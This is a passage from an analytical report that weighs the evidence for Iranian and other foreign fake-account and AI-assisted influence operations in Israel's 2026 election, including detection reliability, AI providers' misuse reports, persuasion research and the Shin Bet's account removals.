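The persona Rebecca Elia was still active a year and a half after Ynet first named it. In *Fake Israelis, real danger*, Feuer (2026) reported having 45 Facebook friends in common with the persona, including journalists, political activists and academics. By then the persona was that of a 34-year-old football fan who had attended a Tel Aviv high school and hated Netanyahu. Its posts drew hundreds of likes and shares.

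Feuer wrote about a new report by FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute on foreign networks, with Iran, Russia and Qatar as the main suspects. Elia's reappearance means that at least part of the report covered the already known network of 60 profiles. Feuer calls her part of a "foreign influence network" but does not attribute it to Iran.

Feuer writes that most of the networks spread messages against the right-wing government, attacked the police and the Central Elections Committee, and encouraged Israelis to emigrate. FakeReporter's progressive roots would, if anything, make it keener to find foreign support for the right, so it is more believable when it exposes fake accounts that side with the government's opponents.

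The network's anti-Netanyahu tilt doesn't fit the best-known election-day falsehoods very well. The false stories about crowds of Arab voters and spoiled right-wing ballot slips were useful to Netanyahu. A foreign operator might still have helped spread them, since Emerald Divide had right-wing personas too, but a network of people pretending to hate Netanyahu would not be the first place to look for their source.

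### Two investigations in the last weeks of the campaign

On 27 September, Euronews' Arabic service (2026) reported that investigators working from publicly available information had found a network of accounts that used Israeli identities to join domestic political debates. The investigators claimed to see signs of a connection to Iran. Euronews attributed the link to them and put its headline, "Iran is manipulating the elections in Israel", in quotation marks. The report suggests that suspicious accounts were active a month before the vote, but they cannot be counted as an additional network because other investigators may have already described them.

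Israel National News' *Political interference* (2026) reported a much larger number a week later, summarising an investigation by the journalist Ayala Hasson for Kan, Israel's public broadcaster. Hasson presented a study by an unnamed American company, which had examined roughly 55,000 profiles in Israeli political discussions and classified tens of thousands of them as bots, or accounts operated by software. Much of these accounts' activity consisted of replies to real Israelis' posts. Some attacked Netanyahu or praised his rivals, but the company found them in discussions of parties across the political spectrum.

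According to Kan's investigation, some accounts had first posted about a different subject. The company's study found that about 40,000 bots spread anti-Israel messages in the 48 hours after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Some of the accounts active then later stopped posting and returned for the election campaign, and some also took Israeli names and suitable photographs. One operator may have redeployed its accounts, or somebody may have sold them, since old accounts are worth more than new ones and a buyer would naturally change the name.

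The company linked a "significant portion" of the influence operations to Iranian actors, and others to Qatar and Turkey. Without a figure for the Iranian portion, or the evidence for it, readers can infer little about Iran from the large total. FakeReporter's investigators examined their 60 profiles individually, but 55,000 are too many to check that way, so the company presumably relied on software. If 30,000 of the profiles belonged to real people and the software misjudged even one in twenty of them, it would have labelled 1,500 real people as bots, 25 times the size of FakeReporter's network.

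In one of Kan's examples, from October 2023, fake accounts circulated footage of the Bibas family's abduction and claimed that the Hamas gunmen were helping the family. Foreign-linked accounts had therefore exploited the family before Shiri Bibas's likeness was used in the election-day material. This is too little evidence to connect those accounts with that material, since pictures of her were widely available by 2026.

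### Iran, Isnad and Doppelgänger

On 22 October, five days before the vote, INSS published a report on three foreign efforts in Israel: Iran's, a campaign called Isnad, and the Russian operation Doppelgänger. Its six authors included David Siman-Tov and Danny Citrinowicz, who had each co-written one of the institute's 2024 studies. Guterzon (2026) reports on the Israeli site mako that the six found no evidence that the three efforts were coordinated in Israel, although all three inflamed existing disputes, such as the one over drafting ultra-Orthodox men.

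Isnad is the network most easily mistaken for an Iranian operation. It calls itself a grassroots movement, and an exiled Egyptian activist founded it, according to Al-Monitor. Siman-Tov's article in The Jerusalem Post links it to the Muslim Brotherhood, the Sunni Islamist movement from which Hamas grew, and says that it operated from Turkey. Its hundreds of fake profiles on X posted thousands of messages in favour of ending the Gaza war on terms that suited Hamas. *The ISNAD Campaign in the Israel–Iran War* (Siman-Tov, 2025) describes how it used fake Israeli profiles to make these messages look like criticism from inside Israel.

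In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, Isnad's accounts became especially active and tried to frighten Israelis about the damage in Israel. An observer who judged them by content and timing would probably have attributed them to Tehran. An account that demoralises Israelis during a war with Iran is therefore not necessarily Iranian.

The name *Isnad*, Arabic for "support", is also ambiguous, because an apparently unrelated group of hackers that appeared during the same war called itself the Cyber Isnaad Front. Ben Am found technical and behavioural similarities between this group and earlier operations by Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan, a front company for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A report of "Isnad" activity might therefore refer to the Brotherhood-linked campaign or to hackers with probable Iranian ties.

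Doppelgänger, a Russian network, is better known in Europe, where it created fake news sites. JISS, a Jerusalem think tank, described a little-publicized operation that the network had run in Israel and asked whether Russia would step up its efforts before the 2026 election. INSS listed Doppelgänger among the foreign efforts active in the campaign. Nothing suggests that the network was working for Iran.

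The INSS researchers distinguished direct attempts to influence the vote from ongoing operations that made use of the campaign season. They put most of the activity in the second category, where they considered changing votes a secondary aim "if at all", and they expected the operations to continue afterwards. This is consistent with the history of the 60 profiles, which were active long before the campaign. An Iranian account posting on election day was therefore not necessarily trying to change the result.

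INSS itself tracked Isnad on X, but the rest of its report draws on FakeReporter's documentation and on research by three companies, Golden Owl, Alethea and ClearSky. The report therefore does not independently confirm FakeReporter's work. If INSS and FakeReporter agree about an Iranian account, both may be relying on the same investigation.

### "Miriam Kozak"

The campaign's most successful persona was probably "Miriam Kozak", who had more than 20,000 followers on X and posts with millions of views. X removed the account in mid-October, after FakeReporter reported it. Guterzon writes that the profile was definitely foreign and possibly Iranian.

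Kozak also ran a Facebook group supporting Naama Lazimi. This was probably the group in FakeReporter's letter to the Knesset, though there could have been two. If it was the same group, the attribution had weakened in the ten months since Ynet reported, without qualification, that an Iranian operator ran it. FakeReporter may have become less sure, or Ynet may have overstated FakeReporter's finding. Until someone explains the difference, "possibly Iranian" is the safer description.

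On the eve of the vote, four days after the INSS report, Rad reported researchers' findings on Iran-linked accounts that posed as Israelis. The accounts may overlap with those in earlier reports, so they can't be counted as a separate network. The Shin Bet had just removed several accounts it had selected itself, but did not say which countries were behind them.

Excluding duplicates, the reports since late 2024 describe three suspected Iranian operations that look separate: the 60 profiles, Kozak with the Lazimi group, and the Arabic-language accounts. Even these might share an operator. The accounts in the Euronews and Kan stories could belong to any of the three or to none. So could "Daniel Omer", the account whose threat against the Netanyahus FakeReporter tentatively linked to Iran in August. Counting each report as a separate operation would make the Iranian effort look far larger than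 the evidence supports.

### Ben-Gvir's fake supporters

In late September FakeReporter exposed a network that closely resembled the foreign ones, but traced it to an Israeli party. More than 100 profiles with AI-generated pictures posed as ordinary Israelis and promoted Otzma Yehudit, the far-right party of Itamar Ben-Gvir, the national security minister. Ettinger (2026) reports in *Ben-Gvir’s secret online army?* that they also attacked his rivals on the right, including Bezalel Smotrich, the leader of the Religious Zionist Party, and attacked Channel 14 when it criticised him. Under each post, the accounts repeated one or two arguments in many variations. The replies were so uniform that FakeReporter suspected AI was writing them.

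FakeReporter linked the network to the office of Ofer Rosenbaum, the party's campaign manager. It said the fake profiles were all connected to a few genuine accounts with direct links to the campaign. How much this proves depends on what the connections were. If the genuine accounts coordinated with the fake ones or supplied their messages, the campaign was almost certainly involved. But if the fake profiles only followed and replied to the genuine accounts, an outsider could have produced the same pattern, because anyone inventing a Ben-Gvir supporter would have that person follow Ben-Gvir's campaign. Kan's investigation also warned that a politician or party doesn't necessarily run the bots that support the politician.

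In their 2022 INSS study, Orpaz and Siman-Tov included the 40 accounts with photographs of RE/MAX employees among suspected foreign operations. The accounts posted caricatures of Ben-Gvir and called for a split in the joint list on which he was running. Four years later, FakeReporter judged another set of fake accounts, also focused on quarrels on the far right, to be the work of an Israeli campaign. Both judgements could be right, but an Israeli rival would have had at least as much reason as Iran to want the 2022 split.

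### Why an AI-generated persona does not identify a state

An AI-generated portrait is good evidence that somebody wanted a false identity, but it doesn't point to a foreign state, because foreign states don't use such portraits much more often than everyone else does. Ben Am found that Iranian operators seemed to depend on commercially available AI tools, which Israeli campaign managers and criminals can buy just as easily. One criminal used a deepfake of the Bank of Israel's governor to advertise a fake investment.

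Israel has probably used the technique against Iran, too. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) examined a coordinated network of more than 50 fake X profiles that ran an AI-enabled influence operation aimed at Iran. They judged that an Israeli government body, or a private contractor working closely with one, was most likely responsible. The use of AI alone could not have supported that conclusion, since Iranian operators were also using AI in Hebrew-language influence operations.

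AI can make a foreign operator harder to tell from a domestic one. Ynet reported that the operators of the 60 profiles used AI to write correct Hebrew and to alter profile pictures so that nobody could trace the originals. A stolen photograph can sometimes be traced to its owner, as happened with the Canadian student.

### From these networks to election day

It is unclear whether any of these networks belonged to the Iranian-linked infrastructure in FakeReporter's election-day report. The two anonymous outlets that spread false stories about Ra'am and the Druze that day do not share a name with any account described here, but this is weak evidence against a connection because the operators of the 60 profiles had already shown they could easily change names.

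The 2022 election also suggests that searching for already known accounts could miss the important ones. The operators of that year's election-day boycott campaign used accounts that were only ten days old, so an investigation published a month earlier could not have included them.

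## The AI-generated material the networks used, and what is known of its effect

The best evidence that Iranian operators use generative AI comes from the companies that supply it, because they can read the operators' prompts. But most of the cases these companies have published were aimed at audiences outside Israel. When an account poses as an Israeli, investigators usually have only its posts and must infer whether the operators used AI. There is little doubt that Iranian operators have these tools, but it is much less certain how much of the Hebrew material they made with them.

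In *How Iran is preparing to influence Israel's elections*, published in July, Citrinowicz (2026) predicted that AI would be the campaign's main tool. He also wrote that dozens of people work in Revolutionary Guards units devoted to influence operations against Israel and other targets. If he is right about the staffing, AI would appeal to these units because a few dozen people can't write convincingly as hundreds of different Israelis without help.

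### Hebrew text

A language model can turn an instruction in Persian into a Hebrew post in the voice of a student or a reservist, then write ten variations on it. Ifrah (2026), in *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn*, says the technology can produce flawless Hebrew within seconds and at minimal cost. That is a fair account of what it can do, but it is not evidence that a particular network used it this way.

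In the two most specific examples, Car Online told Iranian volunteers to write Hebrew posts with ChatGPT, and, according to Ynet, the operators of the 60 profiles used AI to correct their Hebrew. The Car Online instructions are better evidence because they state the method.

The AI companies' reports add little about Hebrew-language material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes three Iranian state-aligned accounts whose operators worked in Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English. They planned to reach 20 languages, which may have included Hebrew. In the Iranian case that OpenAI published in October, the operators generated text in Persian and English. The absence of Hebrew from these cases is only weak evidence that teams targeting Israel don't use AI, because they may use another company's model or run a freely available one on their own computers.

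### Profile photographs

In September 2026, Google described how Iranian operators were trying to make AI-generated faces more convincing. According to Ynetnews, the operators asked a language model to write detailed instructions for an image generator, specifying the studio lighting, camera angle and skin texture. They also told models to write as psychological-warfare experts or energy-market analysts.

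Google could presumably see these requests on its own service, so the use of AI is demonstrated rather than guessed from how a picture looks. It is unclear which accounts used the faces, or whether any of those accounts posed as Israelis.

### "Daniel Omer" and the Ceausescus

The Ceausescu picture that "Daniel Omer" posted on X showed menacing soldiers around Netanyahu and his wife, and its caption included the words "It's them or us." Ifrah does not say how the picture was made. The scene never took place, and the picture was probably made with an image generator, which would have been the easiest way in 2026, though photo-editing software would also have worked. The use of AI is undocumented, and it does not affect FakeReporter's tentative link between the account and Iran.

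In September The Jerusalem Post's *Israel struggles to counter AI-powered foreign disinformation campaigns* made the claim more definite, dropping the word "appeared" and stating that FakeReporter had linked the account to an Iranian operation. The article used the post to introduce a passage on AI's fluent Hebrew. It offers no evidence that AI wrote the caption, though a reader could easily conclude this from the placement. Anyone with decent Hebrew could have written a caption of a few words.

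The account's name led people to take a foreign provocation for an Israeli's threat, and Netanyahu's supporters spread the picture because it outraged them. The deception did not require anyone to believe that soldiers had really surrounded the couple, so whether AI made the picture matters less than it might seem. Labelling it "AI-generated" would not have told people that the account was foreign.

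Another network used almost the same tactic. In March 2026 Yoav Eliassi, a right-wing influencer known as "The Shadow", shared a post in which an account named "Nira Levy" called for the prime minister's assassination. Eliassi thought the account was genuine and attacked the government's opponents over the post, according to Ynetnews' *Iran's propaganda machine is already operating inside Israel*. The account belonged to Isnad, the pro-Hamas campaign, which the article says is run by real users in Arab countries. So Iranian networks are not the only ones to use fake Israelis to threaten Netanyahu, and the tactic doesn't require AI.

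### Scenes of damage

The boldest claims about Iranian AI concern fabricated war footage. FDD's *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), published three weeks into the war, describes AI-generated scenes of rockets striking central Tel Aviv and smoke pouring from a high-rise in Bahrain. It attributes most such videos to influence networks linked to the Iranian government.

The scenes are a good example of the genre, but "most" is hard to establish without a representative collection of the videos and a known origin for each. People all over the world made and shared fake war footage in 2026, some of them for advertising revenue, so a video that favours Iran could have come from any of them.

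Other reports are more cautious, or concern different actors. Graphika (2026) called "likely AI-generated" the pictures that accompanied exaggerated claims about downed American drones. According to Israel National News' *Iranian online accounts exposed for impersonating Israelis* (2026), Israel's Diaspora Ministry reported in June on dozens of fake Iranian accounts that exaggerated war damage, though this doesn't require AI. Ifrah describes doctored pictures of burning buildings from June 2025, but they came from Isnad, not Iran.

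Ynetnews warns that AI lets Iranian operators produce images of destruction within seconds of a siren. Speed is probably the main advantage, because in the first few minutes after an attack frightened people want pictures and there are few genuine ones, so even a mediocre fake has little competition. A fake would also be more believable because Iranian missiles had hit Israeli cities.

### Replies in bulk and invented journalists

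AI is well suited to writing replies because they are short, repetitive and tedious to write. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a likely Iran-linked operator who prompted ChatGPT in Persian for batches of short comments in English and Spanish. Accounts on X posing as locals then posted the comments, which were about American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics.

Some of those accounts may have been among the fake British profiles that Cyabra saw go silent during the June 2025 war, since both groups argued about British politics on X that spring. If so, OpenAI's records would be evidence of an Iranian origin that doesn't depend on the internet blackout. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two groups.

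On 8 October, three weeks before the Israeli vote, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a more ambitious Iranian campaign, which it called "Bogus Bylines", that combined mass commenting with articles by invented journalists. The operators used ChatGPT to improve articles and pitches to editors under seven Western-sounding names. OpenAI found nearly 100 of the articles, published from July 2025 to October 2026 in small and medium-sized outlets and syndicated publications, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*.

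One of the seven, "Noah Lamington", wrote about Israeli politics. The Jerusalem Post found an article under that name in International Policy Digest, headlined "The Knesset Revolt Netanyahu Couldn't Prevent". Of the AI companies' Iranian cases, this is the closest to the Israeli campaign, but few undecided voters in Israel are likely to have read an English article on a foreign-policy website.

Iranian operators had already used what looked like an AI-generated news anchor in December 2023, when they interrupted streaming television services and replaced the programmes with a fake news video. According to Microsoft findings reported by Asharq Al-Awsat, this was the first Iranian influence operation the company had detected in which AI played a key part.

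In Israel, the replies most strongly suspected of being AI-written came from Ben-Gvir's fake supporters, which FakeReporter traced to an Israeli campaign.

### "Iran Today"

"Iran Today" has a Hebrew website and channels on YouTube, Telegram, X and Instagram, all of which glorify Iran and Hezbollah. Ynetnews calls it overt propaganda presented as a legitimate media outlet. Unlike with the personas, readers can see from its name which side it is on, even if they don't know who runs it.

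The article does not say that Iran Today uses AI. Someone publishing in Hebrew on five platforms would have good reason to use it, but a Hebrew site is not in itself a sign of AI, because Iran's state broadcaster was producing Hebrew material long before language models could.

An openly pro-Iranian outlet probably persuades very few Israelis. It could be more useful as a source of ready-made Hebrew material for covert accounts, much as the "Patriotic Israelis" Telegram group mixed Iranian propaganda with real Israelis' comments. This is a guess, which an investigator could test by checking whether the covert accounts repeat the outlet's wording.

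### How reliable is detection?

Software for detecting AI-written text has performed poorly on short posts. In 2023 OpenAI released a detector that caught 26 per cent of AI-written English texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. If AI wrote 100 out of 1,000 posts, a detector with those error rates would correctly flag 26 of them and wrongly flag 81 posts by people, so about three-quarters of the flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI warned that the tool was very unreliable below 1,000 characters and worse in languages other than English, and withdrew it within six months.

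Detectors have improved a great deal since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial tool made almost no errors on English passages of medium or greater length. A ten-word reply in Hebrew is much harder to classify because it contains so little text. Investigators can draw more reliable conclusions by looking at many accounts together, as FakeReporter did when it noticed that the Ben-Gvir replies were uniform. However, uniform replies could also come from a person with a list of talking points.

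Pictures sometimes offer better evidence, because some companies' image generators add an invisible watermark or a record of the image's origin. Either one is strong evidence of AI, but many generators add neither and a screenshot can remove the record, so a picture without them may still be AI-generated. Outsiders then have to rely on visual errors, which have become rarer, or on forensic software, which can be wrong. A confident finding that a picture is AI-generated, such as FakeReporter's about the polling-station image, is therefore more credible when the investigators explain how they reached it.

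A watermark can show which company's tool made a picture, but only the company might be able to find out who asked for it.

### What a model provider can see

A model provider may see an operation while the operators are still choosing targets and writing the material, whereas a watchdog first sees it when the posts appear. The provider can also see the language of the instructions, details of how the user connected, and unpublished drafts.

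Anthropic attributed the three accounts it banned to actors working in or for three Iranian propaganda bodies, one of them under the culture ministry. Access to its model, Claude, is blocked in Iran, so the operators used VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) and foreign phone numbers, but they told Claude where they worked. Anthropic combined these remarks with the institutional branding on their documents and public information about the people involved. A watchdog looking at a Hebrew Facebook profile has almost no chance of identifying the people behind it in such detail.

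These operators used AI for more than posts. They had Claude produce campaign plans, operating manuals, systems of personas and databases of targets. During the 2026 war, one of the operations falsely attributed claims to American research institutions, including RAND and Brookings. Anthropic says such work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. A watchdog would not see the planning behind a campaign, and might judge it amateurish from its posts when that planning was quite elaborate.

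Providers can also match a published text to its draft, which an outsider would not have. In one Iranian case, OpenAI found that an operator seemed to have generated articles with its models and rephrased them before publication, possibly to avoid detection. OpenAI compared the meaning of the two versions and concluded that one was very likely a rewrite of the other.

But AI providers also see only part of an operation. Anthropic says that it loses visibility once an operation goes live, and then relies on public sources and other companies. Operators also move between models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports a Chinese case of this. In a Bangladeshi operation, Anthropic saw at least 1,500 requests for image prompts, but Claude doesn't generate images, so the pictures must have been made elsewhere. No provider can see what an operator does with an open model on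 a private computer.

The companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse, so the cases can't show how common Iranian use of AI is. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in appearing to catch abuse early, which may influence their reports that an operation had little impact.

To combine the two kinds of evidence, FakeReporter could give an AI provider the text of suspicious Hebrew posts, and the provider could search its records for drafts of them. A match would show that AI was used and might reveal the operator's location. No one has published such a match for the accounts suspected in the Israeli campaign.

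### Who saw it

Iranian operators sometimes find an audience. OpenAI rated the Bogus Bylines operation four out of six for impact because it placed articles in mainstream media. One outlet that ran them had nearly two million Facebook followers. Anthropic rated the Iranian operations it examined at three on the Breakout Scale, a similar six-step measure of how far material spreads beyond where it began. Most of the content in Anthropic's nine influence cases, which came from several countries, drew little or no authentic engagement.

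These scales measure spread, and an article can spread widely without changing anyone's mind. The operators' own figures are not reliable evidence of effect either. OpenAI said that the people behind Bogus Bylines, like those in a Russian case it published at the same time, used misleading methods to exaggerate their effectiveness. Any Iranian claim of success in Israel, even in a leaked report, would therefore need careful checking.

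FakeReporter told Ifrah that nearly one-fifth of the disinformation campaigns it had identified got information into the Israeli media as genuine news. That is a serious failure by newsrooms, but the figure covers campaigns from several countries, and a campaign with thousands of posts counts if a single item gets through. The figure may also be too high for foreign campaigns in general, since a watchdog is more likely to notice a campaign that reaches the news.

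Isnad's low reach per post may explain why operators want this kind of help. In the first ten days of the 2026 war, it published more than 2,300 posts and comments on X, which received over 660,000 impressions, according to Ynetnews. That is fewer than 300 each on average. Eliassi alone had hundreds of thousands of followers. AI can produce more posts with little effort, but one angry influencer may reach more people than a thousand of them. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, made a similar point in Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024), saying that the main obstacle for these campaigns was distribution, not content.

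Foreign material also had to compete with a great deal of AI-generated domestic material. Researchers at Israel's Open University examined more than 50,000 campaign posts by politicians and parties and found deepfakes in almost 15 per cent. Kennedy (2026), in *Inside the world's first 'AI election'*, reports that the share was just under a third for Likud and over a quarter for Netanyahu. Many of the deepfakes were obvious jokes, but others were hard to tell from real footage.

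Kennedy also cites an analysis by Ifigenia Moutzi, a disinformation researcher, in which AI-generated election posts received nearly three times as many likes as other posts. The difference may not be due to AI, because politicians with large followings, whose posts get more likes anyway, may use AI more than others do. A fairer test would compare AI-generated and other posts from the same account on the same subject.

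### Does it change votes?

The best study of exposure to a foreign campaign found no sign that it changed people's views. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combined a survey of 1,496 Americans with data on what appeared in their Twitter feeds before the 2016 presidential election. The researchers surveyed the same people repeatedly, so they could check whether those who saw more Russian posts changed their views more.

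One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to Russian posts, and strong Republicans saw the most. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Exposure had close to zero relationship with changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect on the average user. It can't exclude a small effect, or a large one on a few people, and it covers only one platform. The Russian operators also wrote their posts before generative AI existed. Repeating the study in Israel would require linking voters' feeds to a list of Iranian accounts, and investigators disagree about which accounts belong on that list.

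Experiments have produced much bigger effects. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns attributed to Iran or Russia and had GPT-3, an early language model, write articles making the same claims. They tested both sets on 8,221 Americans. Agreement with the claims was 24.4 per cent among people who read nothing, 47.4 per cent among readers of the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent among readers of the AI version.

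So even a model that is now very old was almost as persuasive as the professionals. But the participants read a whole article because the researchers asked them to, and answered immediately afterwards. Many of the claims also concerned foreign policy, on which people often have weak opinions, and it is much easier to convince someone that sanctions caused a medicine shortage in Syria than to change an Israeli's mind about Netanyahu.

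Before the 2024 American election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 people talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about ten points towards that candidate.

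Ten points is a large effect, but the participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot that could answer their particular objections. The Iranian-linked accounts known from the Israeli campaign mostly posted and commented publicly. An operator could use AI to hold private conversations at scale, and Anthropic found that Iranian exiles linked to an opposition group had done something similar. They had Claude imitate a real activist's writing and talk to his contacts, apparently without the contacts' knowledge. If Iranian operators did the same in Hebrew, the chatbot experiments would become much more relevant.

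A false story could also reach voters indirectly, through a chatbot's answer, which would not add to the original post's view count. Kennedy cites a survey in which a quarter of Israelis were considering or intending to use chatbots to decide how to vote. In Ifrah's article, David Siman-Tov warned that hostile actors could pollute the information that such systems draw on. The worry is reasonable, though Siman-Tov gave no Israeli example.

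Average effects can also mislead in Israel because of its electoral threshold. A party needs 3.25 per cent of the vote to enter the Knesset, and in 2022 the left-wing Meretz party missed it by about 4,000 votes. An effect too small for a survey of 1,496 people to detect could therefore decide whether a party wins four seats or none. This possibility isn't evidence that Iranian material changed 4,000 votes in 2026.

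The studies also measured opinions and votes more than trust in the count. Siman-Tov told Ifrah that foreign operators may not need to change the result, because it is enough to plant the idea that the election is rigged. Measuring that effect would require surveying the same Israelis before and after they saw such claims. It would also be hard to separate the effect of foreign claims from that of domestic ones, because Likud was saying that the election had been stolen.

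My best guess would be that the known Iranian posts changed few votes.

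## What the Shin Bet, the police and the elections committee did

The Shin Bet has informers, intercepted communications and legal powers that FakeReporter lacks, so if it said that particular accounts were Iranian, that would be strong evidence. No such statement is known from the 2026 campaign. Israeli officials repeatedly named Iran in general warnings, but when they announced that they had got accounts removed, they did not say which country was behind those accounts.

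### Warnings about Iran in July

The director of the Shin Bet, David Zini, was due to brief the intelligence subcommittee of the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee in a closed session on 27 July. His remarks to lawmakers are known only second-hand. According to IsraelInfo, a Russian-language Israeli news site, he said in closed sessions that most attempts to influence the election came from Iran, and that bodies in Russia and China were also involved. People who attended described him as extremely worried. Citrinowicz wrote on 28 July that Zini had told the subcommittee the Iranian operations had already begun.

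Zini seems to have meant it, since IsraelInfo also relayed a Channel 13 report that he ranked the election as his agency's second-greatest worry, after large-scale attacks. The agency sent delegations to other countries to learn how Russia and Iran had tried to influence their elections. The elections committee planned manual backups for the dozens of computer systems it would use on voting day.

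The warning is good evidence that the Shin Bet believed Iran was active, but weak evidence about any particular account, since Zini is not known to have identified one. Such warnings are also partly routine. The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset FADC chief tries to pit Shin Bet against High Court* points out that every Shin Bet chief had given them over several rounds of elections, and that cyber experts thought the foreign attempts had consistently failed.

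IsraelInfo also reported that Israeli intelligence had forecast Iranian interference in three stages. Before the vote, Iran would try to influence which parties and alliances ran. On election day it would activate "sleeper cells" in closed social media groups and plant false news, and afterwards it would attack the legitimacy of the result. The next morning, Citrinowicz presented almost the same three stages as his own analysis. He may have been repeating an official assessment, or journalists may have presented his ideas as one. In the second case, the forecast is not separate official evidence.

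The second stage closely resembles what FakeReporter suspected on 27 October. But FakeReporter had warned the Knesset about sleeper cells in December 2025, so the watchdog and the officials may have been drawing on the same ideas. The forecast is also general enough to fit almost any false story that spread on voting day.

### What Bismuth and Halevi added

Boaz Bismuth, the Likud lawmaker who chairs the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, said on 27 July that Iran would try to turn the election into "another front", according to the news site Walla. He wanted the security agencies to prepare for physical violence against elected officials, above all the prime minister. He also said that a mysterious series of appointments at the Central Elections Committee raised questions.

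Noam Sohlberg, the Supreme Court justice who chairs the elections committee, replied that he was a little surprised. He said he knew of the reports about the appointments and was having them checked, but that he considered all the recent appointments suitable and trusted the people involved. Bismuth was unconvinced. Zini asked the lawmakers to keep the elections committee out of political fights.

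IsraelInfo reported in its headline that Bismuth believed Iran was at work inside the elections committee. In the remarks it quoted, he raised Iran and the appointments on the same occasion but did not say that Iran was behind the appointments, though a listener could easily have connected them. He had combined two subjects in a similar way in a letter to Zini on 1 July. He made an ordinary request for updates on hacking and foreign influence, and he also wrote about the High Court, which had frozen the election of a new state comptroller after allegations of tampering with the secret ballot. He implied that the court might intervene in the Knesset election too. The Jerusalem Post saw no connection between the comptroller dispute and foreign interference, and it is hard to find one.

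Another Likud lawmaker, Amit Halevi, made the most partisan claim. Israel National News' *Concerns over foreign interference* (2026) quotes him as saying that Iranian forces were trying to remove Netanyahu and "install the left in power". He said there were clear indications of this, but the article gives none. Citrinowicz argues that Iran backs neither side and wants to deepen the division between them, and IsraelInfo attributes the same view to the Shin Bet.

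On the public evidence, Citrinowicz's explanation is better than Halevi's. Most of the foreign networks in FakeReporter's August report attacked the right-wing government, which supports Halevi's view, but suspected Iranian accounts had also attacked Naftali Bennett's government.

Netanyahu chose Zini to lead the agency, and critics feared that Zini would intervene in the election on Netanyahu's behalf. If the accounts of the July briefings are right, Zini did little there to help Likud. He defended the elections committee's independence, and his agency's reported view of Iran's aims contradicted Halevi's, so there is little reason to discount these particular warnings as partisan.

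### The removals of 22 October

Five days before the vote, the Shin Bet announced that it had acted against social media accounts. According to Kikar HaShabbat, an ultra-Orthodox news site whose report stays close to the Hebrew statement, the Shin Bet, the Cyber Department of the State Attorney's Office and the Central Elections Committee had located "several profiles" that served foreign influence activity ahead of the election. The site reported that those accounts were no longer online.

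The Shin Bet referred to "several profiles" (*mispar profilim*) without giving a number, but news outlets soon used words that implied more. Kikar HaShabbat's own headline has "many accounts", and Israel National News' *Shin Bet busts foreign interference campaign ahead of elections* (2026) has "numerous". The Hebrew phrase could naturally describe five or ten accounts, and nothing in it suggests an operation on the scale of the 55,000 profiles in Kan's investigation.

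The Jerusalem Post's *Shin Bet deletes online accounts linked to election interference* says the accounts' activities "could allow" foreign influence. In the Hebrew report, the Shin Bet says outright that the profiles were being used for it. The hedge was probably added in translation.

The three bodies described the operation as joint but did not say who did what. Rad writes that the Shin Bet acted in consultation with the other two. Most likely, the Shin Bet supplied the intelligence and the Cyber Department made the requests to the platforms, which is part of its regular work. The elections committee's role is the least clear. It may have advised on whether the accounts threatened the vote, or only given its approval, which would have helped protect the Shin Bet from accusations that it was interfering in a campaign on its own.

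The legal basis is also unclear, because press reports of the announcement mention no statute or court order. The Cyber Department often works without one, by telling a platform that certain content breaks its terms of use and asking the company to remove it. Civil rights groups challenged this practice, but Israel's Supreme Court allowed it to continue in 2021. If the department used this practice here, no judge had to approve the removals, and the companies made the final decision. The Jerusalem Post reported in its headline that the Shin Bet deleted the accounts, but a security agency can't ordinarily do that on a foreign company's service.

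This method is fast, which is useful five days before an election, but outsiders cannot check the result. Investigators sometimes mistake a real person's account for a fake one, and an Israeli who lost an account this way might never learn that the state had asked for its removal. Publishing the account names afterwards would have let outsiders look for such mistakes.

### What the missing country does and does not reveal

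The Shin Bet withheld the operators' identities, the countries involved, the platforms, the messages and the number of accounts. According to Rad, it described the campaign's purpose as sowing division and weakening national resolve. That description fits what Israeli officials say about Iran, but it fits Isnad and the Russian operation Doppelgänger about equally well.

Some of the coverage made an Iranian connection look firmer than it was. The Jerusalem Post's article on the removals also covered an interview from the day before, in which Netanyahu said that Iran and its proxies were considering ways to influence the vote and threatened to respond with unimaginable force. Three days later, the paper's *Police remove X accounts involved in attempting to influence election* placed the Shin Bet's announcement just above a summary of research by Golden Owl, an open-source intelligence company.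 In late September, Golden Owl had linked accounts posing as Israelis to Iran, and several of them had claimed that the election would be stolen. (This is probably the investigation that Euronews' Arabic service reported at the time.) Netanyahu's warning and the research are reasonable background, but neither shows that the accounts removed on 22 October were Iranian.

Iran is still the most likely single source, because Zini had named it as the main one in July. But he had also mentioned Russia and China, and security officials had told The Jerusalem Post that Turkey was trying to influence the election through social media. Several accounts could have come from any of these countries, or from more than one.

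The Shin Bet may have known who ran the accounts and kept quiet to protect an informer or a technical method. But it had publicly blamed Iran in earlier cases such as Jewish Fist, so its silence in October may mean that it was less certain this time. The date may also have been a reason for its silence. Netanyahu had just listed Iran's leaders among those who wanted him defeated, and his campaign would have immediately used an official announcement that Iran was running fake accounts.

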